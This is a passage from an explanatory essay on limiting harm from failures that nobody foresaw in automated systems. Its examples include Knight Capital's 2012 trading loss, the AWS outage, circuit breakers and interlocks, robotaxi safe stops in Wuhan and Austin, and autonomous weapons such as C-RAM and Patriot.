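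Engineers still have to choose which faults to test. If AWS had shut down one of the three programs that updated its DNS records, the other two would have kept working, and the test would have made the design look sound. To expose the race condition, engineers would have had to slow one program for long enough while another ran at full speed.

Engineers also keep these experiments small to protect customers, so they may miss failures that begin only above a certain size. A robotaxi company could test for some of these failures without blocking roads by having several hundred parked cars request help at once and measuring how long the last one waits. This would reveal a shortage of staff, but not how much longer each request takes when the streets are dark and crowded.

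### Starting with a small fleet

In a staged deployment, a company starts with a few machines and adds more as it fixes the problems it finds. The machines operate among real people on real streets, but a mistake affects fewer people than it would in a full deployment. The table uses invented numbers to show what three stages might reveal about a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 trips.

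| Cars | Trips | Chance of seeing the fault | Pairs of cars that could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 45 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 95% | 499,500 |

The first two stages would probably miss the fault. They would also reveal little about how the cars affect one another, because a fleet 100 times as large has about 11,000 times as many pairs of cars. Ten cars are unlikely to block each other in a side street or overwhelm the remote staff.

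A company that expands after a first stage with few problems assumes that the next district and its residents are like the first, and that people have stopped changing how they act around the cars. Pedestrians have little chance to learn what the cars will do from a small fleet, so they may start testing them only after the company has put hundreds on the road.

### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal surprises that no test included, but they bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system, whose engineers fixed faults as the program failed. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units.

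Common faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more running will show whether it has.

Reporting depends on somebody recognising an incident and being willing to report it. A pilot who selects the wrong mode and corrects it two seconds later may not think it worth mentioning. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a comparison that UNIDIR reproduces, contrasts the hope that organisations learn by trial and error with the worry that they deny responsibility, file faulty reports and rewrite history. Even accurate reports don't guarantee a remedy. For example, emergency calls about sleeping robotaxi passengers continued for years after San Francisco officials complained about them.

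### Perrow's case that some accidents are normal

All these methods leave some combinations untested. After the Three Mile Island accident, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the people are. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that designers didn't anticipate and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled one, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

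Perrow argues that adding backups doesn't solve the problem, because each one creates new interactions and can encourage people to take more risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept this part of the argument in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) and illustrate it with the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its rocket. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first one failed, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too.

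UNIDIR's 2016 paper applies Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons, describing them as likely to be complex and tightly coupled or part of larger systems that are. A stealthy drone or a submersible may be out of contact for long periods, so a harmful interaction could develop with nobody watching. If the weapon relies on machine learning, even its operators may not fully understand how it makes decisions. A human supervisor serves as a backup but may be unable to correct the weapon in time if they can't see what it is doing.

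Military goals can also conflict with safety. A commander may want radio silence to surprise an enemy, but this prevents the operator from monitoring the weapon. Making the weapon predictable would help its operator but also its opponent. UNIDIR concludes that teaming people with machines would probably not be enough to prevent lethal accidents. One option it discusses is a ban or moratorium until countries agree on how to prevent accidents and verify that they are doing so, though it considers the prospects poor. Few if any such weapons existed in 2016, so the argument relies on an analogy with reactors, spacecraft and trading programs rather than on a record of accidents.

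### The reply from organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of them as "nearly error free". The researchers attributed this record to habits that other organisations could learn. Staff worried constantly about small failures, and people with direct knowledge could act without waiting for permission, as on a carrier, where even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

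Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits would work as well elsewhere. The researchers who studied the habits chose organisations with good records, so their work doesn't show that the habits produced those records. The organisations also knew their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, which is seldom true of a company that updates its software every few weeks. And the researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences.

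Letting the junior sailor stop a landing also works partly because stopping is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Driverless cars have the same problem, since stopping is safe on a quiet street but not in front of an ambulance.

### Leveson's reply and the trouble with measuring

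Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He rated whole industries by their complexity and coupling, and put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous. Yet airlines have very few accidents, while mining and oil refining, which he rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have had many. Leveson and colleagues argue that coupling is mostly a design choice. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Designers can also remove a hazard without adding complexity, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one.

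Perrow's terms are hard to test because he offered no scale for them. UNIDIR quotes his description of tight coupling as having no slack between two items, but that doesn't tell an engineer how much slack is enough. Leveson and colleagues go further and say he never defined coupling, which seems too strong given that description. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly from how often they had accidents. If so, those judgments can't explain the accidents. He wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing the scheme on other systems.

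Low accident rates are weaker evidence against Perrow than Leveson and colleagues suggest. They point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. By the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation shows only that the rate is probably below one every 20 years. The near misses Sagan collected don't settle the matter either, because readers can take them as evidence of luck or of good defences.

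### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about what would happen if a company changed its staff, its safety habits or its design:

| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Complex, tightly coupled systems keep having accidents, even in well-run organisations, and backups eventually stop helping | Such a system runs for long enough without a serious accident to rule out all but a very low rate |
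| High reliability | With the same technology, organisations with better habits have far fewer accidents | Organisations adopt the habits and their accident rates don't change |
| Leveson | Accident rates differ between designs within one industry, and a design with more slack is safer with the same staff | Redesigned systems have as many accidents as the old ones |

A fair comparison would need many similar systems and an agreed way to measure coupling, and serious accidents are usually too rare to provide enough data. Minor failures would be easier to count. For example, a robotaxi company could give its cars in one district more time to wait for remote help, then compare the number of blocked roads there with the number in a similar district. That would test Leveson's prediction about slack, but only for minor failures.

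In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) found that long-term safety management had steadily reduced accidents and deaths in some industries, and called some kinds of system "remarkably safe". That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's theory, in which good management makes little difference. But McDermid and colleagues also warned that systems are becoming complex and interconnected faster than engineering methods are improving. If they are right, an industry's good safety record is weaker evidence about the systems it is building now, because those systems differ from the older ones.

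## How can a system limit harm from what nobody foresaw?

Designers who can't find every failure in advance can still limit how much harm a failure does before someone corrects it. Scharre calls that amount of harm a system's damage potential. It depends on how dangerous the task is where the system performs it and on how long the system can keep failing. A driverless car has a higher damage potential on a crowded street than on a closed track.

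How long a failure continues depends largely on how people can intervene. If a machine waits for approval before each action, a person can step in after the first mistake. If it keeps going until a supervisor stops it, the number of mistakes depends on how fast the machine works and how soon the supervisor notices. A machine that is out of contact continues until it finishes the task or, if it is a weapon, runs out of ammunition. Scharre adds that identical machines usually share the same flaws, so designers should total the potential damage from every copy in operation.

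### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces this to a job that a technician had left unfinished.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

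When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete and had not retested Power Peg, so it never stopped sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

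Spread evenly over 45 minutes, Knight's loss was about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have saved about $450 million. This is a simplification, because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got out of its positions, and smaller positions would probably have been easier to sell. The trading was probably uneven too, because staff looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

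Knight had the information it needed for a cut-off. The trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and at that rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

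Knight's router had one limit, on the price of each order. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. Even if it had applied, trades at reasonable prices could have added up to a ruinous total.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it didn't consider more broadly how to prevent mistaken orders from any source. A limit on the firm's total position would have reduced the harm from both failures without anyone having to predict them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's (2013) findings.

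### Checks and limits on automated changes

In the AWS outage, a slow program overwrote a new plan, or list of addresses, with an old one, because it had checked the plan's age only once, before it started. A standard remedy is to make the check part of the write. The program instructs the database to install plan 100 only if the plan in use has a lower number. If plan 150 is already in use, the write fails. The database performs the comparison and the change as a single step, so no other program can act between them. The clean-up program needs the same kind of check as part of each deletion, so that it can't delete a plan that is in use.

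AWS switched off the programs involved worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before restarting them, though it didn't say how. It also promised further protections against applying incorrect plans, which matter because even the newest plan can be wrong. One such protection might be to reject any plan that leaves an address with no machines behind it.

AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health tests trigger a failover. Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 70 to carry its load. Network settings then arrive late, so 50 healthy machines fail their tests. Without a limit, the load balancer removes all 50 and overloads the rest. If it can remove only 20, the service keeps 80 working machines, which is enough to carry its load.

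When the machines really are broken, the limit can make more requests fail. The service then keeps 80 machines, of which 30 don't work, so about 38% of requests fail. If the software had removed all 50 broken machines, the remaining 50 could have served at most 50/70 of the load, and about 29% of requests would have failed, provided the overload didn't bring down more machines. Setting a limit therefore assumes that a sudden wave of failed tests is more likely to come from a faulty test than from broken machines.

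AWS is adding a limit on incoming work, based on queue length, to the system that distributes network settings. A similar limit would have helped the lease manager in the earlier example, which fell permanently behind when 5,000 requests arrived at once. Suppose it had accepted only the 1,000 requests it could process before they expired and made the other servers retry the rest later. It would have finished every request it accepted and, at 100 a minute, cleared all 5,000 in 50 minutes. AWS announced new recovery tests for the lease managers themselves.

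### Circuit breakers

A market circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves too far too fast. A five-second pause helped end the fall in E-Mini futures during the Flash Crash, and regulators afterwards pursued wider use of such halts. Scharre reports that a handful occur on an average day, and that more than 1,000 occurred on one day in August 2015. Smaller flash crashes have continued, so circuit breakers seem to limit these events more than prevent them.

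A circuit breaker halts trading when a price falls too far, whatever the cause, so it can help even when nobody foresaw the cause. But it responds only to price moves, so it can miss a firm's losses. The SEC lists 37 shares whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A halt triggered at 10% would probably have missed most of the 154 shares involved, and Knight would have gone on losing money in those. Markets therefore need limits on prices, and each firm also needs a limit on its own positions.

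Somebody must also have the authority to stop all the participants at once. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but Scharre points out that no outside body can pause the fighting between two armies' autonomous weapons.

### Interlocks and simple backup controllers

An interlock blocks a command unless some condition is met. A microwave oven, for example, won't heat while its door is open. Scharre describes a similar safeguard in C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. C-RAM automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person also has to confirm each target, so a friendly aircraft has two protections that work in different ways.

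Interlocks work best when a command is dangerous in one clearly defined condition. If the danger depends on distance and speed, designers can add a second controller that is simple enough to test thoroughly. The main software drives without interference inside a set boundary. If it reaches the boundary, the simple controller takes over and performs a single action, such as braking.

The difficult part is placing the boundary. Suppose a hospital robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and takes 0.1 seconds to react. It needs

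2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.2 metres

to stop. If the simple controller takes over 1 metre from a wall, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. If it takes over at 5 metres, the robot will hardly be able to move in a busy corridor. A boundary of 1.5 metres seems sensible, but only for things that stand still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop, so the boundary would have to be at least 2.85 metres. Even a very simple controller depends on an assumption about how people move.

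The simple controller must also be running. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking might have played this role, but it didn't work while Uber's software was driving.

Reaching the fallback state may not end the danger, either. When an earthquake hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, its three active reactors shut down automatically, as planned. They still needed cooling, and because the earthquake had cut off mains power, diesel generators started up to power it. But the earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which went over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

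### When is it safe to stop?

The usual fallback for a vehicle that can't continue safely is a safe stop, in which it halts or withdraws. Stopping protects a person standing in front of the vehicle but may do little for people inside or behind it.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across the city of Wuhan. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, writes that over a hundred cars stopped and some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, writes that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

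Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police said nobody was injured and blamed a suspected system failure. The cars may therefore not have been making a planned safe stop, but a planned stop in the same lane would have left the passengers in much the same position.

A stopped vehicle can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo stood across a road in Austin and blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes footage of the scene. The next day, San Francisco's emergency management director complained that her city's responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Texas has since adopted rules that require companies to have emergency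 response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In its July letter to developers, NHTSA wrote that their technology must "get out of the way" of first responders, so stopping in place is not enough when a vehicle is blocking them.

But moving out of the way can be more harmful than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian too, and stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over after many types of collision, so the car moved forward, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise later changed the software so that the car would stay stopped after a collision like this one. The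 company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so even a large test programme could easily have missed it.

| Response | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | A person is in front of the vehicle or under it | The vehicle is in a fast lane or an ambulance's path |
| Continue slowly to a better place | The vehicle can still sense its surroundings | The sensing is what failed |
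| Hand over to a person | Someone is already watching and has time to act | Only seconds remain, or hundreds of vehicles need help at once |

Whether a faulty vehicle should stop or keep moving depends heavily on how long it would be stopped. As an invented example, suppose a car with a damaged sensor is in the middle lane of a ring road. If it stops, the chance that someone runs into it is 1 in 1,000 each minute. If it crawls to the next exit, the chance of a collision is 1 in 200 each minute for three minutes, or about 1.5% in total. The risk from stopping takes 15 minutes to reach that level, so stopping is safer if help arrives sooner. If help takes two hours, the risk from stopping is about 11%. A company therefore can't judge whether stopping is safe without knowing how soon it can reach the car.

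Handing over to a person works only if that person can take effective control. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive driver in dense, fast traffic. A US air crew over Serbia in 1999 was better placed to intervene. They were using a missile's camera to guide it towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. He could do this because he was already watching and steering, and because there was somewhere harmless to send it.

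People can fail as safeguards and still limit the damage. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its operator approved the shot. Crews then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days after the first incident, an operator responded to a false missile track by switching a battery to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and shot down a US Navy jet. Scharre argues that crews were able to halt the system once they saw what had happened, whereas a Patriot with no human supervision could have gone on to hit many more friendly aircraft. That is plausible, though nobody can know how many aircraft the crews saved.

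### When the safeguard causes the trouble

Every safeguard acts on the system it protects, so it can also interfere with that system. The lock on the Tupolev's thrust reversers, AWS's automatic failover and the rule that held a robotaxi beside its attacker all caused trouble this way. Even undoing a change, a common first response to a software fault, made things worse at Knight.

Braking can also create risk. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on Cruise's cars warns that unexpected braking can increase the risk of being hit from behind by a vehicle following closely. It lists a mistaken response to a risk ahead as one cause of such braking. In an earlier recall report, Cruise described a car that had stopped because a speeding vehicle seemed likely to hit its front. Cruise defended this as a choice between two risks, saying that stopping had the least potential for a serious collision.

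Several design rules can reduce this interference:

- Connect the limit to the commands. A limit that only appears on a screen, or doesn't appear at all, depends on someone noticing in time.
- Give the safeguard its own source of information where possible. Cruise's software chose its response to the collision from its own mistaken description of it. A separate sensor under the car might have detected the pedestrian.
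- Limit the safeguard too. It should be able to remove only so many machines or stop only so many vehicles before a person has to approve more.
- Let trained staff override it, and record when they do. AWS's engineers could end the failover because it had an off switch.
- Plan what happens after the fallback. A car that has stopped in a lane needs a second plan if nobody has reached it after a few minutes.
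- Test the fallback with the whole fleet. One car that stops for help is a small obstruction, but a hundred can block the tow trucks sent to fetch them.

These rules can conflict. An override that helps an engineer at AWS might also let a tired operator switch off a brake that is working properly. A second sensor can add false alarms of its own. If either of two sensors can stop a robot and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 trips, the robot stops needlessly about twice in 1,000 trips. If both must agree, false alarms become very rare, but the robot keeps going whenever either sensor misses a person. Designers have to decide which mistake does more harm where the system is used.

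Slack avoids some of these conflicts because it involves no commands. A spare dose of the antibiotic on the hospital ward would help whether the robot was stuck in an alcove, a lift or a fire doorway, and it couldn't block a corridor or send a false alarm. The hospital would have to pay for the dose, store it and replace it before it expired.
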